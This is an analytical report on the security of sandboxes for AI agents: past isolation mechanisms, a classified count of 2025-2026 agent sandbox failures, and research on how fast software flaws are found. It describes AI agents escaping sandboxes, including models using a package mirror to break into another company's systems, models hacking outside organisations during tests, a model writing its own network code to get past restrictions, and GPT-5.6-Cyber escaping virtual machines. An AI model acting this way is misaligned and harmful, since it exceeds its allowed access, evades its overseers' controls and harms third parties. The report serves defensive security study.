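Emulating fewer devices doesn't protect the rest of the hypervisor. Firecracker and QEMU both rely on KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel. Wilhelm (2021), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, published what he believed was the first account of an escape from KVM that needed no flaw in an emulated device. The escape used a flaw in KVM's code for AMD processors. Wilhelm found the flaw about five months after it became exploitable, and Linux developers fixed it in March 2021. He thought most deployments were unaffected because they ran older versions. Dinaburg's experiments in 2026 suggest that ordinary virtual machines with many features remain easier targets.

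### Memory protection in processors

Operating systems rely on the processor to keep programs out of each other's memory. Randal traces this protection to the late 1950s, when engineers wanted several programs to run on one machine without interfering with each other. They worried mostly about mistakes, though one, Edgar Codd, also wrote of preventing "accidental or fraudulent" changes. Cloud companies later relied on the same protection to separate customers sharing a processor. Browsers went further and ran code from many websites on the user's own computer, often with several sites in one process.

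In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit a way processors save time. A processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker's program can detect those traces by measuring how long memory takes to respond, and can gradually work out data it isn't allowed to read. The attacks don't require a flaw in the operating system or hypervisor.

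Meltdown let a program on an affected Intel processor read any memory on the machine. Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and ARM and exposed whatever the attacked process could read. An attacker could launch it from JavaScript in a web page. Both mattered most where strangers shared hardware or a browser process. If only the owner's programs run on a computer, an attacker first has to get a program onto it, and that program can often read the owner's files anyway. An attacker can get code onto a shared rented server just by becoming a customer, and into a browser just by getting the victim to open a malicious page.

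Browser makers first made their clocks less precise to make the delays harder for scripts to measure. The Hacker News (2021) called the fixes available by then a "band-aid". Chrome's engineers built a more thorough solution, Site Isolation, which gives each website its own process. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) says that Spectre and Meltdown had made it unsafe to display pages from different sites in one process. The design also limits what an attacker can steal after taking over the process that displays a page.

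Google turned Site Isolation on for all sites in the desktop version of Chrome 67, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation*. When Google announced the change in July 2018, it estimated that the extra processes added a memory overhead of about 10–13% of Chrome's total use under real workloads. Users accepted the overhead, perhaps because most never noticed it. Mozilla started a similar project for Firefox in April 2018 and began rolling it out three years later.

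By late 2019 Chrome's engineers had fixed bypasses of the new boundary in several features, including those for payments and for keeping a connection open to a server, one of the engineers told PortSwigger. Since then a script that breaks the rules inside its own process has had much less to steal. Chrome used to rely partly on its own code to keep sites apart within a process, and now relies more on the operating system. Stinner and Coghlan had advised Python's users to do much the same.

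Site Isolation doesn't stop speculative execution, and programs on the same machine still share some of the hardware. Randal describes fixing each new variant of these attacks as "a losing battle in the long-term". Wheeler recommends physically separate machines for systems that can't tolerate any leak, because he thinks no software can fully stop two programs from signalling to each other through a shared processor. Few developers need that for a coding agent on a laptop, but a company that runs agents for competing customers has more reason to consider it.

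### Seccomp before and after its redesign

Andrea Arcangeli wrote seccomp in 2005 for CPUShare, a project that let people sell their computers' idle processor time to strangers. A stranger's calculation needed only to read its input, write its answer and stop, so seccomp allowed almost nothing else. A process could use files that were already open, but the kernel killed it if it tried to open another.

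This strict rule suited pure calculation, but most programs couldn't run under it. Randal writes that few people used the original seccomp and that several proposals to improve it failed. In 2012 Will Drewry extended it so that each program could have its own list of permitted system calls. Each list was a small filter program, written in a language that Linux already used for selecting network packets.

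The new design let engineers adapt seccomp to programs Arcangeli hadn't planned for. Chrome used it to confine web pages, and container makers adopted it as one of several layers. In 2013 two researchers used the filters to run untrusted programs on shared servers, which was close to Arcangeli's original idea. Seccomp is the clearest case of successful reuse in this history, but its developers had to change it substantially before the new users arrived.

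A system call filter gives more protection when the confined program needs fewer system calls. According to Unit 42, IBM's experimental Nabla containers make about seven different system calls to the host, and gVisor makes fewer than 20. Both do this by moving most of the kernel's work into the sandbox. QEMU and KVM together may need up to 270, and an ordinary container can need hundreds.

Google's Android engineers could use a seccomp filter to block apps from using io_uring without waiting for anyone to fix it. But seccomp checks system calls, not the individual requests that a program puts in io_uring's queue, so a filter has to allow all of those requests, harmful or not, or block io_uring altogether.

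A filter also doesn't restrict programs that run outside it. In July 2023 Alexander Peslyak, who posts as Solar Designer, asked Koczka whether Android's filter had failed to stop an io_uring attack on Google's Pixel phones. Koczka thought the attack had started from a process that had no filter. Android applies the filter to apps but not to system services, so a malicious app would first have had to take over one of those services. Claude Code has a similar gap in its file tools and helper programs.

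### What the historical cases can predict

The table compares these four cases with the mechanisms that vendors or maintainers stopped treating as security boundaries. Some dates are only the earliest or latest possible, because nobody recorded when a new use began or when someone first noticed a way to escape the isolation.

| Mechanism | New use | First serious finding | Years between | Response | Outcome |
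|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chroot | Confining servers, before 2000 | By 2000 | Unknown | FreeBSD built jails; Linux developers declined to change chroot | Still available, but not as a security boundary |
| Java's sandbox | Running applets, 1995 | 1996 | About 1 | Many separate fixes | Permanently disabled in Java 24 |
| Python's rexec and Bastion | Running applets, mid-1990s | By 2003 | At most 8 | Python's developers disabled both | Removed |
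| pysandbox | Running untrusted Python, 2010 | Three months later | Under 1 | Fixes that removed useful features | Abandoned in 2013 |
| vm2 | Running untrusted JavaScript, 2014 | By 2023 | At most 9 | Fixes, a halt, then more fixes | Maintained, but its developers advise against relying on it alone |
| Containers and user namespaces | Separating strangers' programs, from 2013 | 2014 | About 1 | Fixes, and limits on io_uring and user namespaces | Kept, often with another layer |
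| Virtual machines | Renting machines to strangers, 2006 | 2007 | About 1 | Fixes, and smaller designs such as Firecracker | Kept |
| Memory protection in processors | Separating cloud customers, 2006 | 2018 | About 12 | Fixes, and Site Isolation in browsers | Kept |
| Seccomp | Confining browsers and containers, 2012 | None on this scale | None | Redesign before the new use | Kept |

Java, Python's modules, pysandbox and vm2 were meant for untrusted code from the start, so for them the table counts from their first use.

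Famous failures are overrepresented in this table because people write about a sandbox when someone breaks it or its maintainers abandon it, and rarely write about one that works. Other mechanisms probably disappeared because nobody used them, and left few records. The successes are unusual too, since rich companies such as Amazon and Google depended on them and could pay for repairs. The table's five failures and four successes therefore can't be used to estimate the odds that bubblewrap or Seatbelt will survive.

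The number of years before someone finds a flaw in a mechanism is also a poor measure of its strength, because it depends on when somebody looked, as the blogger suspected in 2007 about virtual machines. Processors had been executing instructions speculatively for many years before anyone published Spectre, and during that time they seemed safer than they were.

Even so, the cases suggest that developers should expect serious findings soon after a mechanism is exposed to a new kind of attacker, since four of the nine mechanisms had one within about a year. An early finding doesn't predict whether a mechanism will last, because virtual machines, which are still used, and pysandbox, which was abandoned, both had one. A few escapes from agent sandboxes in their first years are therefore weak evidence that vendors will have to abandon the sandboxes.

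Whether a mechanism was kept seems to depend on how much its maintainers could take away from an attacker while it still did its job. Google could block io_uring for most programs, and Amazon could drop the floppy drive from Firecracker. Stinner had to remove ordinary parts of Python from pysandbox, and almost nobody could use what was left. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but vendors of agent sandboxes can find out which system calls, devices and services a coding agent never needs, and block those. If agents need nearly all of them, pysandbox will be a better precedent than Firecracker, and vendors will need a second boundary around the sandbox.

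## Where sandboxes for AI agents have failed so far

In most public cases from 2025 and 2026 in which an agent got past its sandbox, or a researcher showed that it could, something other than the kernel or hypervisor let the agent out. A sandbox can fail in five places:

- The isolation mechanism fails when the kernel, the hypervisor or an emulated device has a flaw that a confined program can exploit.
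- The policy fails when the mechanism enforces the rules as written, but the rules allow too much.
- A trust handoff fails when a program outside the sandbox runs something harmful that the agent wrote inside it.
- The network exit, meaning the proxy, filter or service that carries permitted traffic, fails when other traffic gets out through it.
- The setup fails when somebody installs or connects the sandbox in a way its owner did not intend.

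Several cases involve more than one of these failures. The simplest way to count the cases is to put each one under the last thing that had to fail before the agent could affect anything outside the sandbox.

### Coding agents that write files for other programs

Pillar Security's research is the main source on trust handoffs. Cohen and colleagues published seven findings about four coding agents in July 2026 and sorted them into four kinds of failure.

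| Product | What failed | Kind of failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | A Seatbelt profile that allowed whatever it did not list | Incomplete list of forbidden operations | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Access to Docker's background service | Powerful service outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Codex | A list of safe commands that ignored their arguments | Trust in a command's name | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
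| Cursor | A Python extension that ran a program the agent could change | Project files that act as code | Fixed |
| Cursor | Path rules that missed some of Git's settings | Project files that act as code | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hook settings in the project folder | Project files that act as code | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | A task file that the editor ran later | Project files that act as code | Google lowered the severity |

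The last four findings are trust handoffs, in which the agent wrote only where the policy allowed and the editor or one of its extensions carried out the remaining steps.

The first three are better described as policy failures. In Antigravity, Seatbelt enforced its profile correctly, but the profile permitted everything except a list of dangerous operations. macOS offers so many services that Cohen and colleagues call such a list "always one entry short." FreeBSD's developers had avoided this problem in 2000 by allowing a jailed administrator to do only what they had approved.

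The Docker finding is harder to classify. Docker's background service starts containers for the developer and has far more access to the machine than a sandboxed agent does. An agent that can send requests to the service can have it do things the agent isn't allowed to do. This resembles a trust handoff, but the remedy, blocking the agent's access to the service, is a matter of policy. The finding affected three products, but Pillar's table lists a single advisory for it, so the table doesn't show what each vendor changed.

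Codex's list of safe commands failed because the same command can be harmless or dangerous depending on its arguments. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM describe a similar weakness they found in 2025 in an unnamed company's assistant for analysing bug reports on GitHub. The developers had allowed only certain commands and banned some of their options, but the researchers could still run whatever they liked. The developers had based the list on the commands the assistant used most often in benchmark tests, so it reflected what the assistant needed rather than what an attacker could do with those commands.

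Vendors fixed five of Pillar's seven findings, and OpenAI paid a bounty for the one that affected only Codex. Google accepted both Antigravity reports but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. For the Seatbelt flaw, Google said an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google patched neither flaw, and Pillar replied that developers run the risk of trusting a poisoned project every day.

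Google's reasoning follows ordinary practice, since a flaw that needs the victim's help is usually less urgent than one that doesn't. It works less well for a sandbox, because people sandbox a coding agent partly in case it has already read hostile text and started following its instructions. A vendor that treats this as unlikely when rating an escape discounts the main situation in which the user needs the sandbox.

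### Network exits

OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July 2026 through a service that engineers had installed to supply software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, each run had its own container with a command line and Python, plus a browser and a way to install packages if the task needed them. Engineers controlled the network separately from the container.

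Containers normally install packages from public registries. OpenAI pointed its containers to internal mirrors instead, including one running on a product called Artifactory. This made installation more reliable and reduced the containers' direct contact with the internet. But it also made Artifactory part of the sandbox's boundary, because the containers could reach it and it could reach the internet.

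OpenAI's network controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic, connections to forbidden destinations and connections that nobody could trace to a particular model. These are sensible concerns about a program that might misuse the network, but they don't directly cover one that attacks the package service itself. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

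From 8 July, agents used a zero-day in Artifactory to reach the internet, and by 13 July they had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later. During the incident, agents also gained administrator rights on the virtual machine that held their container, so an isolation mechanism failed too. But OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct connection from the virtual machine, and the agent involved had to go through Artifactory, so this report classifies the case as a network exit failure.

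OpenAI had taken Artifactory offline on 5 July after finding that agents had compromised it. It blocked the vulnerable parts and restarted its security evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents used a different flaw. Java's vendors had the same trouble when they fixed individual flaws but left the underlying weakness in place.

After the incident, OpenAI required microVMs for all workloads in this research environment. It at first blocked all outgoing connections from them, and eventually removed Artifactory from the environment. MicroVMs make it harder for an agent to escape from its sandbox to the host, but a microVM connected to the same package service would still have had a route to the internet. OpenAI is also adding two independent layers of network restrictions, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that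 agents can still reach.

Companies use Vercel Sandbox to run code written by agents. Customers can limit a sandbox to approved destinations, which Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* calls "a critical tool to prevent data exfiltration." On 12 October 2026, a security startup called AIR disclosed a way around this limit. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that the weakness involves how servers handle digital certificates. An approved server could pass data to an attacker even though the sandbox never contacted the attacker directly.

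Vercel told AIR it needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the problem, and there was no fix when Smalley wrote the next day. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out, since the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time. Approving a destination always means trusting its server, and the sandbox's owner usually can't see what that server does with a request. Ghosh excluded this risk from the guarantees for his own sandbox, so his users at least know about it.

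Name lookups are another common gap. Before a program can connect to a website, it has to ask a server for the site's numerical address, and that request can itself carry data. VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found this gap in an Amazon service that runs code for agents. Its sandbox mode blocked general internet access but still answered name lookups. The OpenAI research agent described in a September 2026 report used the same kind of gap to reach an outside chatbot.

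Amazon changed the service's documentation to promise only "limited external network access" and to mention that name lookups work. Linux developers similarly said that chroot had never been a security tool. An accurate description helps new customers decide whether the service suits them, but existing customers have to notice the change.

Claude Code's network filter has had at least two flaws. In 2025, Anthropic's sandbox library failed to enforce the network policy under certain configurations, and Anthropic fixed the flaw within three days. A second flaw became public in May 2026 and came from a different mistake in how the software validated connections. VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* advises users to update and to add network controls outside the agent's own process. Both flaws were in Anthropic's newer code around bubblewrap and Seatbelt,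 so they aren't evidence of a weakness in either mechanism.

A sandbox has to leave an exit open for the agent to do its job, so an agent that can't finish a task has a reason to test that exit. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model did this after its proxy stopped working, whereas an ordinary program would probably have reported a connection error.

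### Test environments left connected to the internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked whether its own models had ever reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs and reports three incidents across six of them. In each incident, Claude gained unauthorized access to another organization's real systems while trying to solve a security exercise.

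The environments belonged to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the machines were connected, so it didn't have to defeat any isolation mechanism to get online. Neither company had noticed the open connection, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

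Anthropic keeps more complete records than most sandbox owners, but its first search missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. When Anthropic later found it, the total rose to seven runs, all in environments from the same partner. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident of similar severity.

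In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After more analysis it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. That behaviour doesn't explain why the environments had open connections, and Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

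Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In Anthropic's own sandboxes, automated monitors found no run in which a model broke through the boundary to reach forbidden systems outside, but they did find several misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside. Anthropic has since moved its riskier internal security tests to stronger isolation, and it asks outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed.

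In a similar incident, Meta's Muse Spark model gained internet access during testing and exploited a security flaw at another company. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026), and a spokesperson quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) blamed the internet access on a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to EDRM (2026), Irregular traced the incident to the same problem that Anthropic had reported the week before. Irregular had also run the environment in a separate incident that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August.

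In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular denied that these events were a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action." It is right that no model broke an isolation mechanism, but the developers had meant to forbid internet access, and the models affected outside systems. The events were escapes if the term is defined by what the owner intended, but not if it is defined by the rules actually in force.

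In a later post-mortem, Irregular acknowledged that it had unintentionally given models internet access (CyberScoop, *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). Irregular also argues that testers need to give models internet access to measure their full abilities. If so, testers can't rely on a sealed environment for every evaluation, and have to know which ones are meant to be open.

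On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic treats this incident separately from the Irregular cases. The model failed seriously, but because the access was intended, the incident isn't evidence that a sandbox's setup failed.

The public still knows little about how Irregular built these environments. On 7 August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter asking what isolation the sandbox was supposed to provide and exactly what was misconfigured. Outsiders need both answers to judge whether one wrong setting caused the incidents or the design made such a mistake likely.

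Poor setup also affects commercial products. The GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues attacked ran in a container with access to internal resources, including stored copies of other customers' code. They also tested a platform where users could build agents and run Python. Its container did not limit outgoing connections and did little to filter system calls, and files from one session could remain for the next. The platform's makers imposed few restrictions because they expected users to add safeguards before deploying an agent.

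The GitHub assistant's developers assumed that their company's cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it already hosted other applications. Those applications did a fixed set of things, while an agent writes and runs new code in response to text from strangers. This makes an agent harder to isolate, and the developers did not check whether the containers, which were no weaker than before, were suited to it.

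### Attacks on virtual machines

In the Trail of Bits test, the agent attacked the isolation mechanism directly. Dinaburg ran a virtual machine with QEMU and KVM on his own development computer, which used an older but still supported version of Debian Linux. He told OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model that it was in a security contest and had to break out of the virtual machine and read a particular file. He had the model try this with the software in three different states.

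1. At first Dinaburg left the computer as it was. After about an hour the host froze. The agent had written an attack on a kernel flaw that researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier and that Dinaburg had not yet patched.
2. He then installed Debian's latest kernel. This time the agent escaped through flaws in a library that gives virtual machines network access. The library's developers had already fixed them, but Debian's package was out of date.
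3. Finally he built the newest versions of QEMU and the library himself and left out QEMU features he didn't need. The agent escaped again, using three zero-days and one kernel flaw that Linux developers had fixed but that Debian's kernel still contained. At least one of the new flaws, in QEMU, had no fix when Dinaburg published his account on 26 August.

Dinaburg counts three escapes, but his account shows only two. He writes that the first attack "didn't land cleanly," and it caused only a crash. He has no doubt that it would have worked after some revision, and he may be right, since the agent succeeded twice against newer software. A crash is still serious on a server, where it would stop every customer's virtual machine, but it doesn't give the attacker control of the host.

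InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) treats the test as evidence that virtual machines and operating systems need better maintenance. This fits the first two attempts, in which the agent used flaws that already had fixes. It only partly fits the third, in which up-to-date software removed the easy routes but the agent spent hours finding new ones.

All three attempts in Dinaburg's test were on one computer, with one combination of processor, Linux version and virtual machine software. He reports one attempt for each state, which is too few to work out a success rate. He had also turned off the kernel's protections against processor attacks such as Spectre. The agent tried to take advantage of this but found the method too unreliable, so it doesn't explain the escapes.

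A more important limit is that the agent started outside the virtual machine and logged in to it from the host. Dinaburg chose this setup because he expected crashes, and he reasoned that he could check the final attack for cheating. But an agent on the host may be able to look up which software the host runs, while an agent confined from the start would have to work this out from inside. The test shows that the model could build an escape when it began with access to the host, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly a confined agent would find one.

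Dinaburg is also a security expert. He says he gave the agent little guidance and mainly restarted the computer when it froze, but he set a clear goal, kept the experiment going after crashes and could tell a real escape from a false claim. An agent that began attacking its sandbox during an ordinary coding task would have none of this help, and it might lose its work the first time it crashed the host.

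Vercel's customers were exposed to another hypervisor flaw. Vercel Sandbox runs code in Firecracker microVMs, and in August 2026 the company offered a total of $1 million to people who could break the sandbox. Vercel excluded attacks that only escaped a container inside the microVM, because it regards namespaces as "a developer-experience feature, not the security boundary." Bubblewrap, however, uses namespaces to protect some developers' laptops.

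On 3 October Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed that a researcher in the programme had found a zero-day in KVM, the part of Linux that Firecracker relies on. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that the researcher, Paulos Yibelo, claimed to have taken full control of the host from inside a virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes what appears to be the same flaw, but reports that a virtual machine in Vercel's live service could read the host's memory, while running code on the host had worked only in a laboratory.

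By 5 October Vercel had not published details of a fix or the affected kernel versions. The flaw also matters to other companies, because many services that run agents' code depend on KVM. Supporters of separate kernels should take the case seriously, because the boundary they prefer can fail for every customer of a service at once. But the discovery came from a public contest with large rewards, so such flaws may still be hard to find.

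### Counting the cases

The table covers 24 cases. It omits the first Trail of Bits attempt and the OpenAI model that wrote its own network code, because neither account shows that an agent got out of its sandbox.

| What failed last | Cases | Number | State of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation mechanism | Two Trail of Bits escapes; the KVM flaw at Vercel | 3 | Fixes for some flaws; no details for KVM by 5 October |
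| Policy | Antigravity's Seatbelt profile; access to Docker's service; Codex's command list | 3 | Two fixed |
| Trust handoff | Three in Cursor; one in Antigravity | 4 | Three fixed |
| Network exit | OpenAI's package service and name lookups; Vercel's filter; Amazon's name lookups; two in Claude Code | 6 | Two fixed; Artifactory removed; Amazon's documentation changed; Vercel's filter unfixed on 13 October |
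| Setup | Four at Anthropic; one each at Meta and OpenAI; two in IBM's tests | 8 | Irregular reports no open issues; IBM informed the developers |

The isolation mechanism was the last thing to fail in only three of the 24 cases, as people who want to keep the old mechanisms and repair what surrounds them would predict. But the numbers depend heavily on how one counts. Six of the eight setup failures happened in Irregular's environments, and counting them as one mistake would reduce the setup total to three and make network exits the largest group. The Docker finding affected three products but counts once here. Counting it three times would raise the policy total from three to five.

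The findings depend on where researchers chose to look. Pillar studied coding agents, Dinaburg and Yibelo studied virtual machines, and each found flaws there. None of the 16 research findings came from a team that set out to break the kernel beneath Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, so the lack of such an escape in the table is weak evidence that those sandboxes would withstand a kernel attack.

In the other eight cases, six setup failures and two network exits, nobody planned an attack on the sandbox, so they are better evidence of how sandboxes fail in use. Yet all eight took place in AI companies' own research or testing. In at least seven, the models were working on security exercises, and they often ran without the safeguards of released products. These conditions differ from ordinary development work, such as asking an agent to fix a web page. In none of the 24 cases is it confirmed that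 an outsider hijacked a coding agent and used it to escape from a developer's sandbox.

Vendors also affect which failures become public. Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and other companies may not have searched theirs. Vercel does not reward reports of escapes from a namespace inside its microVM, so researchers have little reason to send them. A company that publishes its failures will look worse in a count like this than one that keeps them private.

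We also can't reliably calculate how often sandboxes fail. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it missed some transcripts. The models in those runs had also been told to attack something, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary coding. For Cursor, Codex and most other products, there are no public figures for how many sandboxed commands run each day or how many misbehave.

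The small number of kernel escapes does not mean that the kernel has few flaws left. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated search that found 948 flaws in Linux that an ordinary program could use to gain greater privileges. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. A strict sandbox would keep an agent from reaching some of these flaws, but an attacker would need only one that was still reachable.

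## Whether heavy scrutiny uses up the flaws

Fixing the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI's search found makes shared-kernel sandboxes much safer if few others remain, but hardly any safer if there are tens of thousands more. Mozilla expects defenders to find all of Firefox's flaws eventually. An owner who expects the same of Linux could install updates promptly for a few years and wait for the flaws to run out, while an owner who doesn't expect that has a better reason to give agents a separate kernel now.

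Engineers who study ordinary bugs expect discovery to slow down. Users run into the obvious faults soon after release, developers repair them, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. If security flaws follow the same pattern, code that has survived years of attack should be fairly safe. But discovery may instead start slowly and speed up, because attackers have to learn a system before they can break it, and they build tools and learn which mistakes its developers tend to make. If so, finding few flaws in the first year is weak evidence that a program is sound.

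### Discovery before today's AI tools

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues compared these expectations with data on 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. For each release, they measured the time until somebody published the first exploitable flaw, and the time from that flaw to the next. If people found the easy flaws quickly, the first wait should usually have been shorter than the second. It was longer in 431 releases, or 62%, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. The median length of the first wait, which they call the honeymoon, was 110 days.

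If people found flaws at a steady random rate, the wait for the first would be the longer of the two about half the time, so 62% is a moderate effect. The paper gives separate medians of 1.23 for open-source products and 1.48 for closed-source ones, which are hard to reconcile with its median of 1.54 for all products, so the size of the effect is less reliable than its direction.

Reused code shortened the honeymoon. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw people found in a release was in new code. Of these first flaws, 77% had also been in at least one earlier version, where nobody had noticed them, so they can't have been very easy to find. Clark and colleagues think attackers benefit from already knowing the old code, and they warn against treating code as safe to reuse just because it has been around for years. The warning applies to agent sandboxes, which consist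 mostly of reused code. However, old code may also produce many flaws simply because there is so much of it.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tracked flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first, through 15 versions between 1998 and 2005. They found that the old code had produced roughly its share of the flaws. At the end, 61% of the lines of code had not changed since the first version, and 62% of the 140 reported flaws had been there since that version.

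Their main result supports trust in scrutiny. Reports of flaws in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model that fitted the data estimated that the rate fell from about one report every 20 days at the beginning to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws. Two years earlier, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that finding and fixing flaws did little to improve software. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became more secure, though newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

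OpenBSD improved slowly. Half of the original flaws that people reported took at least 2.6 years to come to light. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were searching, for how long or with what skill, so some of the decline could have come from less searching. Their model could also count only the kinds of flaws people were finding. Provos's OpenBSD flaw, which Mythos found in 2026, was in the code for nearly the whole study.

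These results can both hold because they cover different periods. Clark and colleagues looked at the first few flaws after each release, while Ozment and Schechter followed one body of code for seven and a half years. The discovery of flaws can speed up for some months while attackers learn a system and still slow down over the following years. The honeymoon is the better guide to a vendor's new proxy or permission checker, which attackers have only begun to study, and the OpenBSD results are better for the kernel underneath.

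But Linux looks worse than OpenBSD. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long more than 5,000 flaws had been in 11 open-source projects before developers fixed them. The average was about four years overall, 4.7 years in Linux, 4.8 in QEMU and 2.1 in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser. The Linux average had also been rising.

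In 2010, a kernel developer told LWN that developers were fixing flaws faster than they added them, so the remaining flaws were mostly old. Alexopoulos and colleagues point out that recent flaws should then have become a smaller share of the total. Instead, the distribution of ages kept the same general shape while the average age rose. They think developers were more likely adding flaws about as fast as they removed them, or faster. However, the code containing flaws was younger on average than the rest, which suggests that code does mature.

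Alexopoulos and colleagues also looked for the effect of fuzzers, an earlier advance in automated searching. Fuzzers feed a program large numbers of strange inputs until something breaks, and open-source developers began to use modern ones widely in about 2016. The researchers expected fuzzers to find many very old flaws at first and then to catch new ones soon after developers introduced them, so that the average age of the flaws found would rise sharply and then drop. They saw no such pattern in Linux, even among the memory errors that fuzzers are best at finding.

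All of this evidence predates current AI tools. Clark and colleagues' data end in early 2008, Ozment and Schechter's in 2005, and the lifetime measurements around 2020. A language model can read code and reason about what its author meant, which a fuzzer can't do, so it may succeed where fuzzers made little difference. But fuzzing is the closest precedent for a new search tool that both defenders and attackers have, and it did not use up Linux's flaws.

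### Anderson's calculation

Even when flaws become scarcer, the defender may gain little, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed this with a simple calculation in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001).

Suppose a large program has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who can afford 1,000 hours expects to find one flaw, because 1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1. A defender with ten million hours expects to find 10,000. But those are 10,000 out of a million, so the chance that they include the attacker's flaw is only 1%. (Anderson's paper prints 100,000 and 10%, which doesn't follow from his own figures. The correct numbers make his argument stronger.)

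A defender who tests for *T* hours has found any particular flaw with probability 1 − e^(−*T*/1,000,000,000). After a billion hours, that probability is 63% rather than 100%, because random testing finds some flaws several times before it finds others at all. To have a 99% chance of having found the attacker's flaw, the defender would need 4.6 billion hours, or 4.6 million times as many as the attacker spent.

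AI changes several of the assumptions behind this result, most obviously how many hours of testing each side can afford. Provos estimates that an AI audit of a piece of software costs tens to low hundreds of dollars, and anyone can buy one. The table shows what happens in Anderson's example if AI multiplies both sides' testing by the same factor.

| Testing by both sides | Flaws the attacker finds | Share of all flaws the defender has found | Attacker's flaws the defender has missed |
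|---|---|---|---|
| As in Anderson's example | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 300 times as much | 300 | 95% | 15 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | Over 99.99% | Fewer than 1 |

When both sides improve equally, the attacker benefits first. With a hundred times as much testing, the defender goes from knowing almost none of the flaws to knowing most of them, but the attacker has 37 usable flaws instead of one. The attacker runs out only after much more testing than that. The inputs are invented and nobody knows where Linux is on this path, but a period of rising discoveries and attacks doesn't rule out the flaws eventually running out.

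Anderson also assumed that different testers find different flaws. If two teams each found 1,000 of his million flaws, they would expect to share one. Kernel developers now receive duplicates every day. *Security bugs*, the kernel project's guide to reporting, tells people to treat any flaw they found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to report the same flaw at once, "often on the same day". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* describes maintainers spending their time pointing people to fixes that were weeks old.

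A defender who runs the common tools may therefore find most of what an ordinary attacker finds, without needing millions of times as many hours. This benefit disappears if the attacker has a better model or searches code that nobody else has examined. Duplicate findings show that current tools find much the same flaws, but they don't show how many flaws those tools miss.

The example also assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find. In real programs, some take minutes to find and others take decades, and a new kind of tool changes which ones are easy to find. The easy flaws are found first, so a tool will find fewer over time even if plenty of flaws remain for the next tool to find.

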